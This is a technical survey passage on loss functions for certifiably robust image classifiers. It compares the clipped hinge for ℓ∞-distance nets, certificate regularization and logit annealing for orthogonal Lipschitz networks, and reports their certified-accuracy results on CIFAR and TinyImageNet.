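MACER's training works even though few inputs reach the radius where its hinge ends. In ℓ∞-distance nets, another kind of certified network, a hinge that almost no input passed was a sign of a problem. In 2021, these nets certified about as many CIFAR-10 images as the best networks trained on interval bounds. A year later, Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture with a different loss and certified a fifth more images. Their loss, like MACER's, leaves misclassified inputs out of the robust term, but for different reasons.

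### A neuron that measures distance

An ordinary neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced it with a neuron that measures the ℓ∞ distance between its input x and its weights w:

u(x) = max over i of |x_i − w_i| + b

For a neuron with w = (0.2, 0.7) and b = 0, the gaps between w and the input (0.6, 0.5) are 0.4 and 0.2. The neuron outputs the largest gap, 0.4. If each input coordinate moves by at most 0.1, each gap changes by at most 0.1, so the output stays between 0.3 and 0.5. Such a neuron never enlarges an ℓ∞ change, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and so is any stack of layers built from it. Between layers, the network can shift the values to a mean of zero, but it cannot rescale them as standard batch normalization does, because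 rescaling would change the Lipschitz constant.

The last layer has one neuron per class, and each class's score is the negative of its neuron's output, so the network predicts the class with the smallest distance. Because the network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, no perturbation of ℓ∞ size at most ε can change a correct prediction if margin/2 > ε.

Ordinary layers can also be 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1, but such networks certify very little. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* with logical functions such as AND and OR of d yes-or-no inputs. Any two different inputs are at distance 1, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible. They prove that on some such datasets, no network of bounded ordinary layers can certify a radius above 1/(2d). A distance neuron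 avoids this limit. If all its weights lie far below the inputs and the bias cancels the offset, it outputs the largest input, which is a logical OR.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that robust ℓ∞-distance nets exist for real training sets. If training images with different labels are always more than 2r apart, a two-layer net with one hidden neuron per training image can certify all of them at radius r, by storing the images and finding the nearest one. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, well above the usual test radius of 8/255. They conclude that the weak results of 2021 were a failure of training. But the proof does not quite cover the networks they trained. With six layers, the construction needs about 16,000 neurons per hidden layer on CIFAR-10, and the trained networks have 5,120. The construction also memorises the training set, so it gives no guarantee for test images.

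### Raising p from 8 to infinity

Taking a maximum makes gradient descent slow. Only the coordinate with the largest gap affects the output, so for each input, only one of a neuron's weights gets a gradient. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found that direct training updated fewer than 1% of the parameters in an epoch. The resulting network's certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 7.02% at 8/255, which is worse than chance.

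They therefore begin with a smoother distance:

u_p(x) = (Σ |x_i − w_i|^p)^(1/p) + b

As p grows, this approaches the largest gap. At p = 8, a weight whose gap is 90% of the largest gets about half as much gradient as the weight with the largest gap. At p = 100, it gets about 0.003% as much. Training starts at p = 8, raises p exponentially to 1000, and ends with 50 epochs at p = ∞, so the finished network is exactly 1-Lipschitz. With this schedule alone, certified accuracy rose from 7.02% to 32.56%.

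While p is finite, though, the network is not 1-Lipschitz. If all d inputs of a neuron move by ε, the ℓp distance can change by d^(1/p)·ε, because it adds up many small changes instead of taking the largest. A network with L layers of width d can therefore have a Lipschitz constant as large as d^(L/p). The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and five hidden layers of 5,120 neurons, so at p = 8 its constant can be as large as 3072^(1/8) × 5120^(5/8), or about 568.

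Brau and colleagues show that the certified radius in the ℓ∞ norm is the margin divided by twice the Lipschitz constant. At a test radius of 8/255, a 1-Lipschitz network therefore needs a margin of 16/255. The table shows how little the same margin guarantees at smaller p.

| p | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Radius guaranteed by a margin of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 568 | 0.014/255 |
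| 20 | 12.6 | 0.63/255 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 4.8/255 |
| 1000 | 1.05 | 7.6/255 |
| ∞ | 1 | 8/255 |

An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect on trained networks. With p set back to 8, they searched for changes of 1/255 to the test images that moved the scores as far as possible. On average, the scores moved 123.5 times as far as the input for a network trained with the old loss and 121.5 times as far for one trained with the new loss. In the worst case they moved 183 times as far. An image can therefore have a large margin at p = 8 and still be very close to the decision boundary. Since the two averages are almost the same, the new loss works around the large constant and does not reduce it.

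### How the hinge lost its threshold

Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained their network on the plain hinge, max(0, θ − margin). They set θ to 80/255, five times the 16/255 that the margin must exceed for a certificate at 8/255. When Zhang and colleagues repeated this training, only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above θ. Training for 4,000 epochs instead of 800 left the share below 2.5%.

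For all other images the hinge equals θ minus the margin, so the loss over the whole training set is very nearly

θ − (average margin)

In this expression θ is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. The radius ε has no effect either, because it entered the loss only through the choice of θ. The network therefore learns to maximise its average margin, whatever radius it will be tested at.

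The average margin is a poor substitute for certified accuracy. At a test radius of 8/255, an ℓ∞-distance net certifies a correctly classified image when its margin exceeds 16/255. Raising an image's margin from 10/255 to 20/255 therefore gains a certificate, while raising another's from 40/255 to 50/255 gains nothing because that image is already certified. The loss rewards both changes equally. It also rewards raising the margin of a badly misclassified image from −50/255 to −40/255.

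Lowering the threshold to 6ε (48/255) or below reduced certified accuracy even on the training images, so overfitting cannot be the cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the early phase of training, when p is small. The scores are then so sensitive that images easily pass a low threshold while still lying close to the decision boundary. The hinge gives these images no gradient, so their margins stop growing. Once p rises, the margins shrink and the images fall back below the threshold, but by then the gradients are too sparse to enlarge the margins again. Consistent with this explanation, the share of images above the threshold dropped sharply when p began to rise and never recovered.

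A fixed threshold therefore has to meet two incompatible requirements. It must be high enough early in training to keep the hinge active, but by the end it should be close to the margin required for certification. The value of 80/255 kept the hinge active early on but was too far above the required margin at the end. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern at other radii, where the best thresholds for the plain hinge were eight times the required margin at ε = 2/255 and four times at ε = 16/255. One could lower θ during training in step with the Lipschitz constant, but they did not try this and changed the loss instead.

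### The repaired loss

For an input with margin m, the new loss is

λ · CE(s · scores) + min(max(0, 1 − m/θ), 1)

where CE is cross-entropy. The second term is the clipped hinge. It equals 1 for every misclassified input, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to θ, and stays at 0 from there on. Only correctly classified inputs with a margin below θ get a gradient from it. MACER's correctness indicator has the same effect on the gradient, but the clipped hinge has no jump at m = 0.

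Cross-entropy drives the early phase of training, at p = 8. It has no threshold, so it keeps enlarging the margins however sensitive the scores are. The scores are multiplied by s, a single learned number that starts at 1. This scaling is needed because an ℓ∞-distance net, unlike an ordinary network, cannot enlarge its scores through the weights of its last layer, and with margins of a few tenths, unscaled cross-entropy is almost linear.

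The weight λ falls as p rises. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with θ = 48/255, the schedule is:

1. For 100 epochs, p = 8 and λ = 0.1.
2. For 1,150 epochs, p rises exponentially to 1000 and λ falls exponentially to 0.0005.
3. For the last 50 epochs, p = ∞ and λ = 0.

At about epoch 700, p passes 100 and λ has fallen to about 0.006. From then on, the Lipschitz constant is below 1.7, so a given margin implies roughly as much robustness during training as it does in the certificate.

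Misclassified inputs get gradient only from cross-entropy, so this schedule shrinks their gradient and removes it entirely in the last 50 epochs. The cross-entropy slope with respect to the margin is at most λs, while the clipped hinge has a slope of 255/48, or 5.3, for correct inputs below the threshold. With s = 1, the hinge slope is 53 times the largest possible cross-entropy slope at the start and more than 10,000 times at the end of the second phase. A larger learned s reduces these ratios proportionally. MACER, by contrast, keeps cross-entropy at full weight on every input until training ends.

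### Results

The table compares the plain hinge with the new loss on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture throughout. For the new loss, Zhang and colleagues report the median of eight runs.

| Test radius | Loss | Threshold θ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Plain hinge | 32/255 | 60.33% | 50.94% |
| 2/255 | New loss | 20/255 | 60.61% | 54.12% |
| 8/255 | Plain hinge | 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
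| 8/255 | New loss | 48/255 | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| 16/255 | Plain hinge | 128/255 | 55.05% | 19.28% |
| 16/255 | New loss | 80/255 | 48.50% | 29.04% |

The gain in certified accuracy grows with the radius, from 3.2 points at 2/255 to 6.8 at 8/255 and 9.8 at 16/255. The drop in clean accuracy also grows, from zero to 2.5 and then 6.6 points. With the plain hinge, clean accuracy barely depends on the test radius, as one would expect, because the loss doesn't depend on ε. On MNIST there was little room for improvement, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3 rose from 92.64% to 93.20%.

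Besides using a new loss, the new networks trained for 1,300 epochs instead of 800, with a higher learning rate and without the special weight decay of 2021. The longer training made little difference, because 800 epochs with the new loss already gave 39.61% certified and 54.52% clean accuracy at 8/255. The weight decay had helped the 2021 network by about half a point, so leaving it out cannot explain the gain.

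Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold at 8/255:

| Threshold θ | As a multiple of ε | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24/255 | 3ε | 35.23% |
| 32/255 | 4ε | 38.47% |
| 40/255 | 5ε | 39.55% |
| 48/255 | 6ε | 40.06% |
| 56/255 | 7ε | 39.46% |
| 64/255 | 8ε | 39.05% |
| 72/255 | 9ε | 38.68% |
| 80/255 | 10ε | 38.31% |

In the last row, the threshold is 10ε, the same as the old 80/255, and certified accuracy is still 5 points higher with the new loss than with the plain hinge. Most of the improvement therefore comes from cross-entropy and clipping. Lowering the threshold to a usable value adds less than 2 points.

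The best threshold, 6ε, is three times the 2ε margin that the certificate needs, so an image stops contributing to the hinge only when its certified radius reaches 24/255. On the training images, certified accuracy peaks at a threshold close to 2ε. Margins are probably smaller on new images than on training images, and if so, the extra margin leaves room for that drop. In MACER's experiments on γ, certified accuracy on test images likewise fell when inputs dropped out of the robust term too early.

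### Why ignore misclassified inputs?

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the clipping. Their ablations at 8/255, each with its best settings, help to judge them.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hinge | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy after subtracting θ from the true class's score | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ fixed at 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
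| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ falling from 0.1 to 0 | 54.30% | 40.06% |

They first argue that cross-entropy already teaches the network to classify, so a hinge on misclassified inputs would duplicate that work and do it less well, because the hinge adjusts only the scores of the true class and its strongest rival, while cross-entropy adjusts all of them. This describes early training fairly, but λ later vanishes, leaving no cross-entropy term for the hinge to duplicate. The ablations also don't show that cross-entropy classifies better here, since the plain hinge had the higher clean accuracy. (The hinge figures are those published in 2021, so other training details may differ.) The two losses probably score so alike because the best fixed scale for cross-entropy was s = 1. At that scale, cross-entropy is nearly linear over the margins of the finished network, so it too raises margins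 without regard to ε.

Another argument is that misclassified inputs have little chance of becoming robust late in training, when the gradients are sparse, so the network should concentrate on easier ones. The experiments with a fixed λ offer a partial test, because they keep a cross-entropy gradient on misclassified inputs until the end. With λ fixed at 0.1, the network reached 58.99% clean and 37.67% certified accuracy. Letting λ fall from 0.1 to zero raised certified accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points. The network could therefore still learn to classify some of the misclassified images, but training on them seems to have reduced certified accuracy. The evidence is indirect, since a falling λ also withdraws cross-entropy from correctly classified inputs. The falling λ beat the best fixed value, 0.02, by 0.8 points on both measures.

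The third argument concerns the shape of the loss. Certified error counts an input as 1 if its margin is at most 2ε and as 0 otherwise, and the clipped hinge stays closer to this count than the plain hinge does. With θ = 48/255 and ε = 8/255:

| Margin | Certified error | Plain hinge divided by θ | Clipped hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −96/255 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| −48/255 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
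| 24/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 48/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain hinge, one badly misclassified image can outweigh several that are close to a certificate. The cap prevents this and makes the loss resemble the error count, but the clipped hinge failed when used alone. With λ = 0 from the start, which leaves only the clipped hinge, clean and certified accuracy were both 10%, the level of guessing. An untrained network misclassifies about nine images in ten, and the clipped hinge provides no way to correct them. Small fixed values of λ were also unreliable. At 0.005, certified accuracy averaged around 37% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Lowering λ during training avoids this because cross-entropy is strong early on, when the network misclassifies most images. Zhang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of starting and final values, and all of them gave certified accuracy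 above 39%.

None of the ablations combines cross-entropy with an unclipped hinge, a test that would isolate the effect of leaving out misclassified inputs. MACER's ablations did not isolate this effect either. The increase from 34.91% to 39.24% in the ablation table comes from the clipping, the exact zero beyond the threshold and the separate weighting of two terms together.

### A schedule over p instead of a ramp over ε

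The plain ℓ∞-distance net was trained without a ramp over ε, because its loss has no perturbation radius to increase. Zhang, Cai and colleagues used a ramp only for a hybrid, in which a small conventional network reads the output of an ℓ∞-distance net. They trained the conventional part with interval bounds and raised its training radius from 0 to 8.8/255 over the first 100 epochs, while p stayed at 8. The hybrid had the best certified accuracy of 2021, 35.42%, with 50.80% clean accuracy. The new loss made the hybrid and its ramp unnecessary on CIFAR-10. Training still uses the schedule over p, because without it the gradients are too sparse from the start.

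The schedule over p still somewhat resembles a ramp. The threshold stays at 48/255, but the guaranteed radius needed to pass it grows as the Lipschitz constant falls. At p = 8, with a constant in the hundreds, an image can pass with a guaranteed radius of about a tenth of a pixel step. At p = ∞, it needs 24 steps. The robustness requirement therefore becomes more than a hundred times stricter during training, even though ε and θ stay fixed.

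### Comparison with later networks

The same group soon generalised the architecture to SortNet, which sorts the gaps |x_i − w_i| by size and takes a weighted sum with rapidly falling weights. An ℓ∞-distance neuron uses only the largest gap. The loss is again cross-entropy with a falling weight plus a hinge on correctly classified inputs only, which SortNet selects with an explicit indicator. The SortNet paper reports 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, but this is the best of eight runs. The median is 40.08%, and the ℓ∞-distance net's is 40.06%. At 2/255 SortNet has a clear advantage, with a median of 56.22% against 54.12%.

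*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) added up to 10 million generated images to the training data and raised SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 to 41.78%. Without extra images, its ℓ∞-distance net reached only 34.25% certified accuracy and 57.34% clean accuracy. Both figures resemble the plain-hinge results, which suggests the paper used the older training method.

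Most later work on ℓ∞ robustness trains conventional networks with variants of interval bounds. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) tuned eight training methods under the same conditions. MTL-IBP, which mixes an interval-bound loss with an adversarial one, was the best on CIFAR-10. The last row of the table shows the two networks from the 2026 verification competition described earlier.

| Network | Clean / certified at 2/255 | Clean / certified at 8/255 |
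|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net, new loss | 60.61% / 54.12% | 54.30% / 40.06% |
| SortNet, best run | 65.96% / 56.67% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| SortNet with generated images | – | 54.75% / 41.78% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| Competition networks, 2026 | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% |

At 8/255, the ℓ∞-distance net's certified accuracy is over 4 points higher than MTL-IBP's at the same clean accuracy, and it certifies each image with one forward pass, while the others rely on a slow exact verifier. Mao and colleagues left such networks out of their benchmark because they considered methods based on interval bounds better across the board, which is not true at this radius. At 2/255, the ℓ∞-distance net falls behind by 10 points in certified accuracy and 18 in clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had expected this weakness. The network is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, whatever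 the test radius, so at a small radius it loses accuracy by being smoother than it needs to be.

Lipschitz networks built for the ℓ2 norm do not give high certified accuracy at large ℓ∞ radii. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that one such network, BRONet-L, has 81.6% clean accuracy but only 21.0% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its certified accuracy at that radius can therefore be at most 21.0%.

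The new loss failed on one dataset, TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. When the SortNet paper applied the 2022 recipe to it at a radius of 1/255, with a fresh search for θ and λ, the ℓ∞-distance net reached 12.57% clean and 11.04% certified accuracy. The 2021 hybrid had certified 16.31%, and MTL-IBP later certified 27.73%. The SortNet paper suggests that the large number of classes may be the cause. With so many classes, most images start out misclassified, so a robust term that ignores misclassified images applies to few images at first. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because a SortNet hybrid whose hinge also covers only correctly classified inputs certified 17.92%.

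## Rewarding margin without an upper limit: certificate regularization and logit annealing

Certificate regularization, a 2021 loss for Lipschitz networks in the ℓ2 norm, leaves out misclassified inputs, as the clipped hinge does, but has no threshold. It rewards extra margin on a correctly classified input by the same amount however robust the input already is. Logit annealing, proposed as a replacement in 2025, reduces that reward as the margin grows.

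### Certificate regularization

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, worked with orthogonal networks, whose layers preserve the length of the gradient during backpropagation. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2. The best earlier orthogonal networks lost about 30 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the radius increased from 36/255 to 108/255. Singla and colleagues attributed this drop to cross-entropy, because its gradient almost vanishes once the loss is small, even if the network could still learn larger margins.

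They first subtracted the certified radius from the loss on every input. A misclassified input has a negative margin, so for these inputs the subtraction added a penalty. They report that this penalty was excessive and that the certificates of correctly classified inputs stayed small as a result. They give no figures, but this is a direct trial of a robust term that covers misclassified inputs, which the work on MACER and on ℓ∞-distance nets lacks. They then cut the reward off at zero:

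cross-entropy − γ · max(m, 0)/√2

The slope of the second part with respect to the margin m is 0 for a misclassified input and −γ/√2 for a correctly classified one. With γ = 0.5, the slope for a correctly classified input is about −0.354 whether the margin is 0.01 or 5.

To choose γ, Singla and colleagues trained a five-layer network with six values and tested it on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images:

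| Accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.10 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.50 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.82% | 75.58% | 75.54% | 75.30% | 74.14% | 73.86% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 59.66% | 59.74% | 60.22% | 60.08% | 60.36% | 60.30% |
| Certified at 72/255 | 42.78% | 42.94% | 43.98% | 45.36% | 46.08% | 46.80% |
| Certified at 108/255 | 26.92% | 28.04% | 29.50% | 31.88% | 33.44% | 34.60% |

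The reward does almost nothing at the smallest radius and a great deal at the largest. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 1 costs 2.0 points of clean accuracy and gains 7.7 points of certified accuracy at 108/255. They chose γ = 0.5 because it cost only half a point of clean accuracy. (The paper also gives γ as 0.1 in places, but the gains in its main CIFAR-10 results match 0.5.)

The main results show the same pattern. Singla and colleagues added the term to CIFAR-10 networks of eight depths, from 5 to 40 layers, and changed nothing else. Certified accuracy at 108/255 rose by 4.3 to 5.1 points, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 108/255 rose by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, and clean accuracy rose or fell by less than a point.

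These gains are the best argument for an uncapped reward. Researchers usually test one Lipschitz network at several radii, and an image that is secure at 36/255 may be far from secure at 108/255. A hinge with a low threshold would stop enlarging the image's margin too early, whereas certificate regularization doesn't require choosing a radius in advance.

### Objections to the constant slope

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* criticises the reward for, among other things, making the gradient discontinuous, because the reward switches on when an input becomes correct. With two classes and γ = 0.5, the slope of the whole loss jumps from −0.50 to −0.85 at a margin of zero. This jump probably does little harm, since MACER trains well even though the size of its slope jumps from about 0.5 to about 30.

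Another objection is that inputs with large margins dominate the gradient. The paper supports this with a plot in which the gradient goes to infinity as p_t, the predicted probability of the true class, approaches 1. This happens because the plot's horizontal axis is p_t rather than the margin. For two classes the margin is log(p_t/(1 − p_t)), so near p_t = 1 a tiny change in probability corresponds to a huge change in margin. The slope of the reward with respect to the margin is constant.

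A weaker version of the objection holds, because certificate regularization gives secure inputs much more influence on each update than they have under cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the slope of the loss at a margin of 2 is about a fifth of the slope at a margin of −0.5. Certificate regularization raises that ratio to about three quarters.

The paper also observes that the network loses clean accuracy as it gains margin. The sweep over γ confirms this, although the tradeoff is favourable when the goal is robustness at large radii.

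### The argument from limited capacity

The argument for a replacement is that a Lipschitz network cannot have large margins everywhere, so increasing the margin on a secure input leaves less for other inputs. For example, if a network correctly classifies two images of different classes at a distance d from each other, the decision boundary must pass between them, so their certified radii can add up to at most d. Brau and colleagues similarly describe the losses for these networks as policies for allocating a fixed margin budget.

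The formal argument in the logit annealing paper uses the ramp loss, which is the clipped hinge with threshold τ. If τ is the largest margin in the training set and γ = 1/τ, then −γ · max(m, 0) equals the ramp loss minus 1. Certificate regularization thus adds to cross-entropy a clipped hinge whose threshold no input exceeds. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average ramp loss on the training set ≥ P_e − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

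Here P_e is the probability of misclassifying a new input and n is the number of training inputs. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well this type of network can fit random noise. R is at most L/τ times the average length of an input, so a small Lipschitz constant L keeps R low.

This theorem gives little support to the idea of a budget because it is about overfitting. It implies that a network with low complexity cannot have a training loss far below its error rate on new inputs, but not that raising one input's margin lowers another's. The bound on R is also very loose. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and its length as a vector is typically above 20. With L = 1 and τ = 2, the bound therefore allows R to exceed 10, which makes the right-hand side negative and the theorem uninformative.

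An experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. No training image reached a margin above 2.0, even with a larger γ. Margins in these networks evidently have a practical limit, whatever its cause.

### Logit annealing as a smooth hinge

The logit annealing loss for one input is

−T · (1 − p_t)^β · log p_t

To compute p_t, one subtracts an offset ξ from the true class's score, divides all scores by a temperature T and applies the softmax function. The standard settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5.

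Without the middle factor (β = 0), this loss is the cross-entropy with offset and temperature that Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert used in 2022. For two classes it equals T · log(1 + e^((ξ − m)/T)). As T approaches zero, this becomes max(0, ξ − m), a hinge with threshold ξ. The offset ξ sets the margin at which the hinge reaches zero, and the temperature T controls how rounded its corner is.

The middle factor, (1 − p_t)^β, anneals the loss. It is close to 1 when p_t is small and falls towards zero as p_t approaches 1, so the loss shrinks faster than cross-entropy. The idea comes from the focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 to reduce the weight of easy examples in object detection.

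For two classes, the slope with respect to the margin is −(1 − p_t)^β · [(1 − p_t) − β · p_t · log p_t]. The table compares this slope with those of the other losses. The hinge has threshold 1, and certificate regularization has γ = 0.5 and includes its cross-entropy term.

| Margin m | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Certificate regularization | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.881 | −1 | −0.881 | −1.097 |
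| −0.5 | −0.622 | −1 | −0.622 | −1.297 |
| 0.1 | −0.475 | −1 | −0.829 | −1.287 |
| 0.5 | −0.378 | −1 | −0.731 | −1.139 |
| 1.5 | −0.182 | 0 | −0.536 | −0.314 |
| 2 | −0.119 | 0 | −0.473 | −0.070 |
| 3 | −0.047 | 0 | −0.401 | −0.0004 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0 | −0.360 | about 0 |

Logit annealing behaves much like a hinge with a rounded corner. Its slope stays near or above 1 up to a margin of about 0.5, drops to one half at about 1.3, and is nearly zero at 2.

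It also differs from certificate regularization in keeping the full slope for misclassified inputs. Replacing certificate regularization with it therefore changes two design choices, because it caps the reward for robust inputs and also includes misclassified inputs in the part of the loss that encourages extra margin.

### Comparisons that change only the loss

The logit annealing paper trained the same ten-layer orthogonal network with different losses. The last three columns give certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii.

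| Dataset | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Certificate regularization | 48.4% | 34.7% | 23.6% | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
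| TinyImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Certificate regularization | 38.5% | 27.1% | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| TinyImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Logit annealing gives a small but consistent gain in certified accuracy over certificate regularization. The paper compares the two in 16 pairs of networks, with three kinds of orthogonal layer and three widths. Logit annealing was never behind at 36/255 or 72/255. At 108/255 it was ahead in 13 pairs, tied in one and behind by 0.1 points in two. The largest gain was 1.3 points.

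That consistency matters because random variation between training runs could explain a single difference of this size. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. All had about the same clean accuracy, but the share of 100 test images that a verifier could certify had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points. Those networks used neither robust training nor a Lipschitz constraint, so their results probably vary far more than those of orthogonal networks. But Le and Cao point out that neither the logit annealing paper nor *LipNeXt* reports confidence intervals.

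The paper also added logit annealing to larger networks that already used EMMA, a cross-entropy loss whose offsets adapt to each input. LiResNet and BRONet are Lipschitz architectures, and the suffixes M and L mean medium and large.

| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet-M | EMMA | 80.5% | 68.9% | 56.3% | 42.7% |
| | with annealing | 81.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 40.7% |
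| CIFAR-10, BRONet-L | EMMA | 81.0% | 70.2% | 57.1% | 43.0% |
| | with annealing | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and 4 million generated images, LiResNet | EMMA | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 53.1% |
| | with annealing | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, BRONet-L | EMMA | 53.6% | 40.2% | 28.6% | 19.2% |
| | with annealing | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| TinyImageNet, BRONet | EMMA | 40.5% | 26.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% |
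| | with annealing | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet, BRONet | EMMA | 48.8% | 36.4% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| | with annealing | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

On CIFAR-10 without generated images, annealing lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.0 points for the medium network and 0.5 for the large one. The paper lists the inconsistent results at this radius among its limitations. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, annealing raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by about 2 points. The slope of the loss may explain the difference. Over 40% of CIFAR-10 test images are certified at 108/255, and many of them probably have margins at which the slope is already shrinking. On the harder datasets, fewer than one image in five is certified at that radius, so the loss still pushes almost all images toward larger margins.

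### How much of the gain comes from annealing

Logit annealing differs from cross-entropy in its offset and temperature as well as in the annealing factor, and the paper reports no result for β = 0, which would separate them. It does vary β on CIFAR-100 with a ten-layer network:

| Accuracy | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48.63% | 48.57% | 49.09% | 49.02% |
| Certified at 36/255 | 35.48% | 35.68% | 35.58% | 35.72% |
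| Certified at 72/255 | 24.36% | 24.78% | 24.46% | 24.34% |
| Certified at 108/255 | 17.19% | 16.66% | 16.38% | 16.05% |

Stronger annealing steadily lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 and makes almost no difference at the two smaller radii. The weakest setting beats cross-entropy by nearly 3 points at 108/255, so the offset and the temperature probably account for most of the improvement.

The annealing factor may have had little effect in the ten-layer networks. An implementation oversight gave them an offset of 2√2 instead of 2, which shifts the slope curve 0.83 to the right. For two classes, an image with a margin of 2, the largest that the paper observed, would then still have a slope of −0.59. With 100 classes, the slope starts to fade at an even larger margin, because many rival classes share the probability and p_t is lower at the same margin. As with MACER, most inputs probably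 never reached the part of the loss where the slope was meant to fade.

The distribution of certified radii on CIFAR-100 shows what each loss favours:

| Loss | Median radius | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 |
| Certificate regularization | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 |

Certificate regularization produces the widest spread of certified radii, with very large radii for some images. Logit annealing gives the typical image a slightly larger radius and certifies the most images at radii up to about 0.6 (153/255).

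The paper does not compare the two losses on CIFAR-10, where certificate regularization had its largest gains. Results from separate papers suggest that its uncapped reward may still be better there at large radii. At a radius of 108/255, the ten-layer network of Singla and colleagues certified 34.15% of test images, compared with 32.6% for the ten-layer network with logit annealing. At 36/255, the network with logit annealing certified more, 63.4% compared with 62.57%. This is weak evidence because the two networks have different orthogonal layers.

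### The loss behind LipNeXt

The largest Lipschitz networks to date use neither certificate regularization nor logit annealing. *LipNeXt*, published in January 2026, trains with EMMA alone, which two of its authors had helped to develop in 2023. Its results on the smaller datasets are:

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
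| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The smallest of these networks is about the size of BRONet-L. It has nearly the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as BRONet-L with logit annealing, and its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 3.4 points higher. The architectures differ and *LipNeXt* doesn't compare losses, so we can't infer from this lead which loss is better. *LipNeXt* does show that a network can reach the best current results without annealing.

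Even the LipNeXt networks certify fewer CIFAR-10 images at the largest radius than an older design when they train without generated images. Prach and Lampert's 2022 network certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Its loss is cross-entropy with an offset and temperature, which logit annealing builds on. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. A high temperature also makes the loss closer to linear, so robust inputs keep contributing to training, much as they do under certificate regularization.

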